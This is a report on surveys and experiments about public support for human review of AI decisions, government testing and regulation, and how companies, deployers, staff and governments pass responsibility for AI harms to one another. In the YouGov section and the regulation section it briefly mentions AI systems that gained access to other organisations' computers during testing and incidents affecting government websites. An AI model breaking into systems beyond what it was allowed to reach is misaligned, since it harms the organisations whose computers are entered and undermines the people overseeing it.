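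The sample was also odd, as two thirds of the participants were men and only 4% were under 30. Kirchberger asked them how their doctor had reacted in "that consultation when you discussed AI information on symptoms", and 91% picked a description of the reaction. Yet in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only 20% of Americans said they had used AI for medical advice. Either Kirchberger's participants were far more likely than most people to use AI for medical advice, or many of them described a consultation that never took place.

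Quinnipiac's poll has a stronger sample, since interviewers phoned 1,397 adults at random between 19 and 23 March 2026. When asked to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, 81% said they would prefer to rely on both AI and a human, 14% on a human alone and 3% on AI alone.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 14% wanted only a human, compared with 63% in Kirchberger's. Kirchberger split the combination of doctor and AI into two options, but that doesn't explain the gap, because the two together attracted only about 35%. People may see reading a scan as more suitable for a machine than making a complex diagnosis. Quinnipiac also told people that the AI was better, which probably made many of them less willing to do without it.

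Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took the 81% as a sign that people don't trust AI. Respondents could equally have made a sensible guess that two readers are better than one. The pollsters didn't tell them that the combination might be worse than the AI alone, as it was in the lung pathology trial, so the poll doesn't show that people would accept more errors to have a human involved.

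A Swiss survey comes closest to separating these wishes. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) asked adults whether seven kinds of decision should be made by a human alone, a human assisted by AI, an AI whose decisions a human can change, or an AI alone. They surveyed 1,514 people in early 2022 and 1,488 in the summer of 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Support for a human alone rose from 18% to 26%, and the share who found AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%. Even in 2023, support for a human alone was much lower than in Kirchberger's survey.

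Americans have become warier of AI in medicine too. In a January 2026 poll of 1,007 adults for Ohio State University's medical centre, SSRS (2026) found that 42% were open to AI being part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. But people don't seem to think less of AI's abilities. Gallup (2026) reports that fewer Americans than in 2023 think AI is worse than a person at giving medical advice, although they still rate it below people on every task Gallup asked about in both years. If people wanted a human only because they thought AI was incompetent, they should have become more open to it. The two polls asked different people different questions, so this is only a hint that something besides competence matters.

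### What a human's presence is worth to people

Experiments can test that idea by varying how well an AI system performs separately from whether a human is involved. In a conjoint experiment, participants choose between two imaginary systems based on written descriptions. Researchers set each feature in the descriptions at random, so over thousands of choices they can calculate how much more often people choose a system when it has a particular feature.

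In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) gave 1,919 American job seekers eight such pairs of hiring systems. The systems wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. In some, the AI decided alone, and in others a human decided after the AI made suggestions or screened applicants. Some systems also offered an explanation, an independent bias audit, the option of a human evaluation from the start, or a human re-review after a rejection.

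Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) reported a similar study of medical AI in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*. Around the end of 2024, they asked 3,000 US adults to imagine having a rash that an AI would diagnose from a photograph. Each participant saw six pairs of visits and chose one visit from each pair. The visits varied in how well the AI performed, from worse than a general practitioner to better than a specialist, and in whether a clinician was present.

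The table shows by how many percentage points each feature raised the probability that people chose a system or visit.

| Feature | Job seekers | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Human involved | 27.2 (a human decides) | 18.4 (a clinician is present) |
| Better performance | 28.5 (wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10%) | 32.5 (from worse than a general practitioner to better than a specialist) |
| Human re-review after a rejection | 15.6 | not tested |
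| Human evaluation available from the start | 12.9 | not tested |
| Explanation of the decision | 12.8 | not tested |
| Outside check on the system | 6.8 (bias audit) | 11.1 (approval by the US drug and device regulator) |
| Representative training data | not tested | 11.9 |

Having a human decide mattered to the job seekers about as much as sparing 20 of every 100 qualified applicants a wrongful rejection. Wang and colleagues caution against treating such effects as exchange rates, so the result doesn't mean that a typical applicant would accept that many more wrongful rejections to get a human decision. But the job seekers preferred human involvement even when the stated error rate stayed the same. Patients cared more about performance, yet a clinician's presence mattered to them about as much as raising the AI from below a general practitioner's level to that level. The description said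 only that a clinician would be present, so their choices didn't depend on evidence that the clinician would improve the diagnosis.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether people value these protections because they correct mistakes. An applicant who wants an appeal only to correct errors should value it much more when the system makes more of them. For example, a human re-review that reverses half of all wrongful rejections would correct five errors per 100 qualified applicants if the system wrongly rejects 10 of them, and 15 if it wrongly rejects 30. The value job seekers placed on an appeal changed by less than three percentage points across the whole range of error rates. Human involvement did not become more valuable to them as errors rose either, though the researchers couldn't show that its value stayed equally steady.

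They suggest that people value such procedures partly for their own sake, perhaps because being heard by a person conveys respect. Older research is consistent with this. Allan Lind and colleagues, whom Wang and colleagues cite, found in 1990 that people judged a procedure fairer if they could speak, even when it was too late to change the decision. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2018 that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even by amounts too small to improve them much.

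The job seekers' answers may also reflect how quickly they took the survey. They were paid an average of 84 pence, at about £10 an hour, which implies that they spent around five minutes on the whole survey. Someone comparing six features that quickly may simply prefer the system with more good points, without working out that an appeal is more useful when errors are common. The job seekers also had no information on how often appeals succeed. The result is evidence against the idea that people calculate the benefits of an appeal, but it is weaker evidence that they would still want one if they knew it rarely worked.

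Adding a human does not always reassure people. Moritz Reis and colleagues showed 2,280 participants identical medical advice and told them that it came from a physician, an AI or a physician using AI. Participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they were told that AI was involved, even alongside a physician. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites a study in which the ability to contest a decision made the process seem fairer, but human oversight had no detectable effect. People may react differently when asked to rate the fairness of a procedure or the reliability of advice than when asked to choose between two systems.

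According to In-Mind, the evidence is strong overall that adding a human makes people more willing to accept AI. They may expect a human to catch mistakes, understand unusual circumstances, be open to persuasion or take responsibility if something goes wrong. Most of those expectations are false if the reviewer has no power to change the decision or no time to read the file. A company can therefore gain its customers' trust by adding a reviewer who corrects nothing, and it has little reason to check whether the reviewer corrects any mistakes.

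None of these surveys and experiments appears to have told people how well human review works before asking whether they wanted it. Quinnipiac described the AI's accuracy but not the accuracy of the AI and the human together, and Bracic and colleagues described the AI's performance but not what the clinician would add. The percentages therefore measure support for human oversight as people imagine it.

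A better survey could first give half its participants some results, for example that physicians using the dermatology assistant CORA made more errors than CORA alone. If support for human review then fell sharply, people had mainly wanted accuracy. If support barely changed, they had mainly wanted something else, which a reviewer might provide even without ever improving a decision.

### Government testing and regulation

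People can also want the government to control AI without caring much whether a person reviews each decision. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation found that 79% of Americans favoured making AI programs pass a government test before they are used for decisions in fields such as banking, hiring and healthcare (*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Support was 84% among Republicans, 81% among Democrats and 63% among independents. The group questioned 1,202 adults from online panels between 30 July and 7 August 2025.

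The method was meant to find out what people think after hearing both sides. In the questionnaire, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), participants read a briefing and then rated how convincing they found five arguments for testing and five against. Experts from both sides had reviewed the material. Between 77% and 84% of participants found each argument for testing convincing, and between 59% and 69% found each argument against it convincing. Many people must therefore have found both sides convincing before deciding in favour. When participants rated the proposal from 0 to 10, 70% placed it above the midpoint and 15% chose the midpoint, which meant "just tolerable".

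The briefing may have tilted the answers a little. It compared testing AI to testing new drugs, and one of the supporting arguments described people losing their homes after a program had wrongly accused them of fraud. The opposing arguments mostly spoke in general terms about innovation, bureaucracy and costs. But the group asked a national sample of 2,509 adults a much shorter version in February 2026, without any arguments, and 78% still favoured testing, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). So the briefing probably didn't create the support. (The short version did begin by saying that the test would protect privacy and prevent unintended biases, which are hard things to oppose.)

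Support is lower when the question is about regulation in general. In the Rutgers survey, 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reports that 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats in a Vanderbilt University poll favoured regulating AI. Many people who support testing loan software may be less sure about a broad promise to regulate.

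Support is lower still when the question mentions a drawback of regulation. In a survey of 1,000 registered voters on 9 and 10 March 2026, published by Napolitan News (2026), 43% preferred to let companies develop AI with limited regulation, 33% preferred strict regulation that might allow countries like China to take the lead in AI, and 23% weren't sure. This question was also lopsided, because it gave a drawback for strict regulation but none for limited regulation. Together with the Maryland results, it suggests that most people do prefer government control, but not very firmly, and that pollsters can strengthen or weaken that preference by choosing which consequences to mention.

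The AI Policy Institute, a polling and research group, studied how wording affected responses in a survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. Its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) describes majority support for measures to make AI's deployment safe, rather than for banning AI or leaving it alone. A moderate option tends to do well between two extremes, so this result is better evidence of what people reject than of which rules they want.

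Many people who want the government to do more to regulate AI doubt that it will do so well. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. About six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. According to The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap between AI insiders* (2026), Americans trust their government to regulate AI less than people in any other country surveyed trust theirs.

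Some of this distrust seems to depend on who is in power. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans without confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose from 54% to 74%. The Rutgers researchers found a similar reversal in confidence that AI will act in the public interest, which rose among Republicans and fell among Democrats. Support for regulation appears to be less partisan than trust in the government to carry it out, since majorities of both parties still wanted strict rules.

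People outside the United States also want regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment conducted in December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. People in all seven countries strongly supported regulating AI. They generally put safety before innovation and preferred public governance to self-regulation by companies, although the strength of these preferences varied between countries and uses of AI. The University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025, and 70% said that AI needed regulation. These studies mainly concern who should make the rules, so they don't show whether people in India or Brazil, for example, would want a human to review a loan decision.

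### How much weight the percentages can bear

People may support human oversight partly because they readily approve of any safeguard. In the Rutgers survey, 76% wanted employers to disclose when they use AI to evaluate workers or applicants, the same share wanted companies to disclose when AI makes decisions about customers, and 77% wanted schools to disclose when they use it to evaluate students. Fewer than 6% disagreed with any of these. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 72% thought it extremely or very important for doctors to tell patients when they use AI in their care. Disclosure sounds harmless, and respondents can agree to it without thinking about how many notices they already ignore.

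People don't support every use of AI or every safeguard equally, though. The Rutgers participants were more willing to let AI assist with hiring than with parole, and the job seekers valued a human decision four times as much as a bias audit. Answers like these, where people must choose between arrangements, are more informative than high agreement with a single proposal.

Many people also know little about AI. The Rutgers researchers asked participants whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate, and the average score was 48%, about what guessing would produce. Daily users scored 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. A loan applicant can legitimately want a hearing without understanding machine learning, but people's limited knowledge makes their survey answers about oversight a poor guide to which safeguards would work. In Kirchberger's survey, 94% thought it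 essential or very important for doctors to have formal training in AI's limitations, yet flawed AI advice misled the physicians in Pakistan despite such training.

Human review can also add expense and delay, which most of the questions ignored. Bracic and colleagues told participants that every visit cost the same. But a clinic with a clinician may be more expensive or have a longer waiting list, and in some places there may be no clinician to see. The researchers note that a strong preference for having a clinician present limits how far AI could extend care to people who now go without it.

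To give reviewers enough time to read every loan file, a bank would need many more reviewers, and it would probably recover their salaries through interest or fees. A pollster could ask applicants whether they would pay more or wait an extra week for this kind of review. Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Henrietta Lyons and others in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. That suggests some people would give up a human reviewer to get an answer sooner.

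Finally, a person can favour a policy without caring much about it. The 79% support for government testing doesn't measure how many people would put testing ahead of prices, healthcare or immigration when choosing a candidate. If few would, a politician can ignore the majority at little risk. The companies that would have to pay for the tests, meanwhile, have a strong reason to lobby against them.

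### Whom people blame

In August 2026, after reports that AI systems had gained access to other organisations' computers during internal testing, YouGov asked the British public who was most responsible for such incidents. 56% chose "the company that built and deployed the AI system", 14% the individual researchers or engineers, 8% the government or regulators, and 7% the company whose computers the AI had broken into. Another 14% didn't know.

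People evidently hold the company responsible first, but YouGov's question included only one AI company, which was both developer and deployer because it was testing its own system. In the loan example, a software company built the program and a bank used it. YouGov's result doesn't show which of the two the British would blame, what they would think of the employee who clicked "confirm", or how they would divide the blame, as a jury can when several parties are at fault.

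YouGov also asked which rules could prevent such incidents. Making companies legally liable for damage their AI causes had 64% support, followed by stricter government regulation of testing (61%), independent audits before deployment (42%), and industry self-regulation (24%). Few people blamed the government, but most wanted it to regulate testing more strictly. These views are compatible because people can hold a company responsible for one incident and still expect the government to prevent the next.

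Americans in the Maryland survey seemed to hold a similar view. One argument against government testing was that the law already holds liable the company that made a harmful program or the organisation that used it. Although 62% found this argument convincing, 79% still favoured testing. Many people therefore seem to want both tests to prevent harm and liability when it occurs.

Experts assign the government a much larger role. In late 2025, 272 AI experts took part in three rounds of *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study associated with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They rated how responsible different kinds of actor were for addressing each of 24 risks, from discrimination to cyberattacks, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("primarily"). The study used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous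 ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers.

Developers of general-purpose AI models received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and governments, regulators and standards bodies, rated as one group, received the same for most risks. Members of the public affected by AI received only 2 or 3 for most, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. One expert explained that they "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". The Dutch parents and the American patients similarly had little power to reduce the risks they faced.

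The experts and the British public differ partly because they were asked different questions. YouGov made people choose one party, while the experts could give several the highest rating. The experts were also rating responsibility rather than blame. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of an actor's obligation to address a risk, its ability to do so and its causal influence on the harm. A regulator can have the obligation and the ability without having caused any harm. If YouGov had asked who should prevent AI systems from breaking into computers, far more than 8% might have named the government.

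The experts' emphasis on developers also depends on the kinds of risk they had in mind. Saeri and colleagues argue that a single general-purpose model can enable many different harms, and that for the most severe ones, deployers or users would intervene too late or on too small a scale. This argument is convincing for a model that helps people write malicious software, but less so for loan decisions, where much depends on the bank's cutoff score, how current its records are and how long its employees have for each file. The software company may control none of these.

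The experts were more certain that developers and governments should both act than they were about how to divide the work. They could give both groups a rating of 5, "primarily responsible", for the same risk. Developers and governments can therefore each agree that the responsibility is serious and still say that the other should act first.

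## How do companies and governments pass responsibility to each other?

Suppose the bank in the loan example refuses the woman because of the debt she has already repaid. The software company can point out that the bank supplied the outdated record. The bank can answer that the program, whose code it isn't allowed to see, gave the debt too much weight. Both can mention the employee who clicked "confirm". If a journalist asks why nobody tested the program before banks began using it, both companies can reply that no law required a test, and a minister can say that companies are responsible for their own products. All of these statements may be true, but none of them reverses the bank's refusal.

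In the *hot potato problem*, each party that could take responsibility for AI harm, especially companies and governments, passes it to another. This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose outdated records cost loan applicants $100,000 a year, and either of two companies could prevent this for $40,000 a year. Few applicants complain, and the companies would dispute who should pay those who do, so each expects to lose only $15,000. Neither will pay for the fix, although it would prevent more than twice as much harm as it costs.

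### Between developer and deployer

In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a program from the company Epic that warns hospitals when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At the University of Michigan's hospital, it missed about two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) quotes an Epic spokesperson's reply that customers "had the ability to tailor the sepsis model to their specific practice".

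This reply has some merit, because patients differ between hospitals and a hospital can choose how readily the program raises an alarm. But a hospital can adjust the program sensibly only if it knows how well the program works on its own patients, and many hospitals have no statisticians to measure that. The developer can't see what happens on each ward, so each side can truthfully say that the other knew something essential.

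Deployers also pass responsibility back to their suppliers. In 2023, journalists accused *Sports Illustrated* of publishing AI-generated articles under the names of authors who didn't exist. According to Richards and colleagues, the magazine's publisher said it had licensed the articles from another company, which had assured it that they were "written and edited by humans". That company supplied articles rather than an AI system, but a bank could similarly point to its supplier's assurances about a score it buys.

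Contracts can make it easier to pass responsibility on. A software licence may require the customer to check every output and may cap what the supplier pays if something goes wrong. The customer may accept those terms because it has little bargaining power, or because it can later say that the supplier kept the workings of the program secret. After harm occurs, neither company has much reason to be candid, since a lawyer could use an admission of fault against it in court.

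### Down to the reviewer and the user

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he hadn't committed, after a facial recognition system matched his photograph to an image from a shop's security camera. Green recounts that representatives of all three companies behind the system blamed the people who had used it. On national television, the police chief later blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said facial recognition hadn't failed. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer.

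The investigation was poor, but according to Green, the chief had also acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Police can use such unreliable leads only if investigators check each one thoroughly, so the people who introduced the system were depending on the staff they later blamed. Williams sued, and in 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and to restrict how its officers use the technology.

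Green argues that rules requiring human oversight encourage this kind of blame-shifting, because suppliers and agency leaders can promote an algorithm's strengths while saying that staff make the final decisions. Austria's public employment service, for example, has an algorithm that helps decide what support jobseekers receive. The service promoted it as objective and precise, but when critics objected, described it as only a "second opinion" that staff would review. Leaders can then take credit for the algorithm when decisions turn out well and discipline whoever approved the ones that turn out badly. Green thinks this would be a problem even if reviewers were good at catching errors, because nobody would ask the leaders whether they should have adopted the algorithm.

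The Detroit case fits this argument but doesn't prove it. Organisations blamed junior staff for failures long before any law on human oversight existed, and Green doesn't compare places that have such laws with places that don't. Still, the laws plausibly make blaming staff easier, because they give the organisation a named person whose job was to prevent the error. UnitedHealth's defence in the nH Predict lawsuit similarly depends on the physicians who signed the denials.

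The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice in doing because of automation. Many accounts of the crash still concentrated on the pilots' mistakes.

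The fatal Uber crash of 2018 followed a similar pattern. In 2019, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Prosecutors then charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had been looking at her phone, but other people had decided that one person would monitor the car alone for hours, and they faced no charges.

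Operators don't always get the blame. Richards and colleagues note that after a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car in California, journalists asked why the company was allowed to sell an unfinished system. The British public also mostly blamed the company for the incidents that YouGov asked about in 2026.

When no employee stands between a company and its customers, the company can pass responsibility to the customers. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, cite the small notice under ChatGPT's answers, which says that ChatGPT can make mistakes and tells people to check important information. Companion apps such as Replika carry similar warnings about their limits. Such a notice costs the company almost nothing and gives it a defence if a user ignores the warning.

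Maitra and colleagues accept that users are sometimes responsible. Courts have penalised lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot invented, which is reasonable because checking sources is part of a lawyer's job and looking up a case takes a few minutes. A lonely teenager has no comparable way to check whether a companion app is giving good advice.

### How often does anyone answer?

Richards and colleagues looked for patterns in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm or near-harm involving AI. In March 2025 it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Since 2023 its editors have tagged reports in which a developer or deployer publicly responds to an incident. Only 48 of the 962 incidents had a tagged response.

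Even that number is too high, because the 163 tagged reports included only five official responses that a developer or deployer had published on its own initiative. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had begun posting racist messages within a day of its release. Most of the other reports described how victims, schools or lawmakers had reacted, or quoted a company answering a journalist, often by blaming someone else. The five official responses promised improvement but contained little about what the companies would do differently.

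The researchers conclude that having an identifiable responsible party did not lead to more accountability. In 45% of all incidents, a single known organisation was both developer and deployer, so there was nobody else in the supply chain to blame. Yet these made up only 33% of the incidents with a tagged response. Incidents where both developer and deployer were unknown made up 9.4% of all incidents but 29% of those with a tagged response.

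The second comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. An unknown developer can't publish a statement, so the tags in those cases recorded what other people did. Many of the cases involved deepfakes, such as fake nude images of pupils at a New Jersey school, after which parents organised and legislators promised new laws. That is a demand for accountability, which may well be strongest where nobody is there to provide it. The sounder finding is that knowing whom to ask isn't enough. Developer and deployer were both known in 71.5% of incidents, or nearly 690, and the researchers found five official responses. (Editors may have missed some, and a company can compensate a victim without announcing it.)

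The cases also suggest what makes companies respond, though each comparison rests on only a handful of them. Large technology companies sometimes responded when they had released a faulty chatbot themselves, but the researchers found no such responses when another business had built its product on the same kind of model. This is consistent with the business in the middle shielding the model's developer. Regulators could force a company to engage when harm to users broke an existing law. Microsoft wrote a blog post after its chatbot Tay offended users, but it opened an inquiry within a month when its AI harmed another organisation.

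The database can't show how often AI harm goes unanswered overall. It relies on news reports, almost all in English, and journalists prefer surprising or controversial stories. A few contributors submitted many of the reports. The database also misses cases that don't reach the news, such as that of a woman who never learns why her bank refused her.

### "Regulate us" and "police yourselves"

Companies also pass responsibility to governments. In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that "the regulation of AI is essential", as Pringle (2024) recalls in *Asking Big Tech to police AI*. Companies have a good commercial reason to ask for regulation. A company that spends three more months testing a model may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't, but a law can delay both. A law also defines how much testing is enough, so a company can show after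 an accident that it did what was required.

But asking for regulation can be a way to postpone it. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed a California bill, SB 1047, that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of the largest models. It argued that the federal government should regulate such models instead, although Congress was not close to passing a comparable law. The governor vetoed the bill.

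In 2026 the requests became more urgent. In June, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for "more serious and binding regulation" and said the government should be able to block unsafe models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He repeated the call for oversight on 12 September, and Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported its general direction. Two days later, President Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

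On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that each company's main commitments were to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to assess them, and have a board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that companies "have to self-police". The text left open whether these steps would later become law. Some of the companies were already doing some of what they promised.

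Governments also have reasons to leave oversight to companies, which know more about their models than officials do. Spending on data centres was supporting growth and the stock market, and Trump saw AI as a race with China in which there would be "no second place", so he didn't want to slow AI development. Politicians who write a rule share the blame if it fails or drives investment abroad. If they rely on voluntary commitments instead, they can say after a disaster that the companies broke their promises. Congress has often waited for a disaster before acting. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Senator Mark Warner told the Associated Press.

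Governments can also blame a supplier. In 2006, Indiana hired a group led by IBM to automate and take over much of the work of deciding who qualified for welfare benefits. Over the next three years the state denied more than a million applications, 54% more than in the three years before, according to Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* (2018). The governor cancelled the contract in 2009, and the state and IBM sued each other. In 2012 the trial judge wrote that neither side deserved to win. After years of appeals, IBM owed the state a net $78 million. The system was much simpler than modern AI, but the dispute shows that a government and its supplier can argue for a decade about what they owe each other in a case that doesn't include the families who lost their benefits.

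### Do the companies want binding rules?

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published an outline for federal legislation, and Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) describe companies that don't trust themselves or each other in an unregulated race. They quote Amodei's argument that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" and add that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after his September essay.

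David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, replied by calling Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The term usually means that an industry controls the agency meant to regulate it, but Sacks used it to mean rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. If audits and risk assessments cost $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on them, while one with $10 million would spend half and might have to close. Sacks wrote that such requirements would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

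Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls that Sacks had made the accusation before, and that Vice President JD Vance had suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors. Sacks has interests of his own. When he accused Anthropic in 2025, Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) pointed out that he and others on the White House's AI team came from wealthy parts of the technology industry.

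The strength of the objection depends on whom a law would cover. Amodei is asking for rules on the most capable ("frontier") AI models, and Congress could exempt the small models that Sacks wants to protect. That would remove much of the unfair burden, but it would also leave unaddressed the risks from smaller models that anyone can download and modify. Even if the rules helped Anthropic against its competitors, they might still prevent harm, just as seat belt laws would be no less useful if the first company to install seat belts had lobbied for them.

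Other critics want regulation but doubt that the companies do. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei supports only rules that favour Anthropic and would revise them if they got in its way. He objects in particular to placing outside evaluators inside AI companies by voluntary agreement. He points out that bank supervisors have influence because the state sends them and can impose fines, whereas evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill, and may hope for a much better-paid job there, will hesitate to criticise it. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, likewise wants the government to regulate AI without letting Anthropic and OpenAI design the rules.

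Karpf was responding to the September essay. In November, Amodei asked for legislation and for government power to block training or releases. This addresses the complaint that nobody could enforce the plan, but not the complaint that a regulated company is drafting its own regulation.

Both kinds of critic could cite the companies' conduct in between. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic proposed a bill that would have overridden state AI laws, which the company had broadly opposed, and that counted an incident as catastrophic only if it caused at least 50 deaths. An Anthropic policy official later retracted parts of the proposal. Anthropic says it opposes overriding state laws unless the federal rules are rigorous, and California already uses a threshold based on deaths. Officials also complained that Amodei attended the White House meeting in September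 without disclosing that Anthropic's models had been involved in safety incidents affecting government websites. Anthropic told them on 8 October, and says it did so once its reviews were complete. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused OpenAI of making vague proposals while wanting to stop states from regulating.

One test of a company's sincerity is whether it supports a specific law that would burden it, and keeps doing so after legislators add penalties. The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but Anthropic endorsed a later California law. Both have also slowed their own work without a law requiring it. Amodei said in November that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, and OpenAI halted the release of a model the day before the White House meeting. Those decisions are hard to explain if the companies only wanted to pass the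 responsibility on. But a company can reverse a voluntary delay whenever it likes, so the companies have a good argument for a law.

### When both sides want control

Companies and governments do not always avoid responsibility, as the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was too unreliable to make decisions to kill on its own. The Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude without restrictions, gave the company three days to back down and then designated it a supply-chain risk, according to Frontier Voices' *Regulation*.

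Here both sides claimed control. Anthropic risked losing the military as a customer by asking for a say in how it used the product. The company could have left those decisions to the military and blamed it for any misuse. The government rejected any restrictions, although letting Anthropic set them would have allowed it to blame the company if they proved too loose or too strict.

Courts have split over the case. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic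 asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government also took control of new model releases that summer, case by case. It asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6 and forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports. Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, called the process "very ad hoc" in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). By the end of June, executives from an industry that had backed Trump's promise to leave AI alone were asking for formal rules, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026).

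Companies and governments often want the power to decide how people use AI, but they tend to avoid answering for the result. The Pentagon dispute was about who could set limits on Claude. Settling it would not by itself determine who must explain or pay if a system built on Claude helped to kill the wrong person. But it might make the answer clearer, because a military that insists on complete control over a model can't easily blame the supplier for how it used that model.

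### Do courts already find someone responsible?

Courts don't have to let companies pass on responsibility. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him that he could book a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

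Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him. In February 2024, the tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to doubt one part of the site more than another. The tribunal applied the existing rules on negligent misrepresentation, without needing any new law on AI, and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

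Some philosophers take a similar view of moral responsibility. In 2004, Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a *responsibility gap*. Their makers and users can't predict what the machines will do, so it seems unfair to blame anyone for the harm they cause. Daniel Tigard replied in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that our practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to handle such cases. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller made a related argument in 2016, comparing autonomous weapons to bridges. Society already decides how reliable a bridge must be and who must ensure that it is. Anyone who falls short of that standard is to blame. If everyone meets it and the bridge still collapses, nobody may be to blame, but society knowingly accepted that risk.

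Being unable to predict a particular error is also a poor excuse for someone who knew errors were likely. The bank, for example, can know that some applicants' files contain outdated debts, even if it can't know which ones. A post on the American Philosophical Association's blog (2025) argues that companies know a good deal about what they don't know, and can test for it. The post finds no obvious gap in responsibility even when many organisations are involved, because the deployer usually controls the system's goals, safeguards and monitoring.

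These arguments are largely convincing against the idea that nobody is responsible because the machine acted on its own. Medsker and Virmani (2026) agree in *The accountability vacuum* that calling a system "autonomous" can hide the people who set its objectives and permissions. By contrast, a paper from Pusan National University proposes sharing responsibility among everyone involved, including the AI systems, according to BetaNews' *Researchers say traditional blame models don't work when AI causes harm*. But a chatbot can't pay damages, and a regulator can't usefully fine it, so any share of responsibility assigned to it might be one that no person has to bear.

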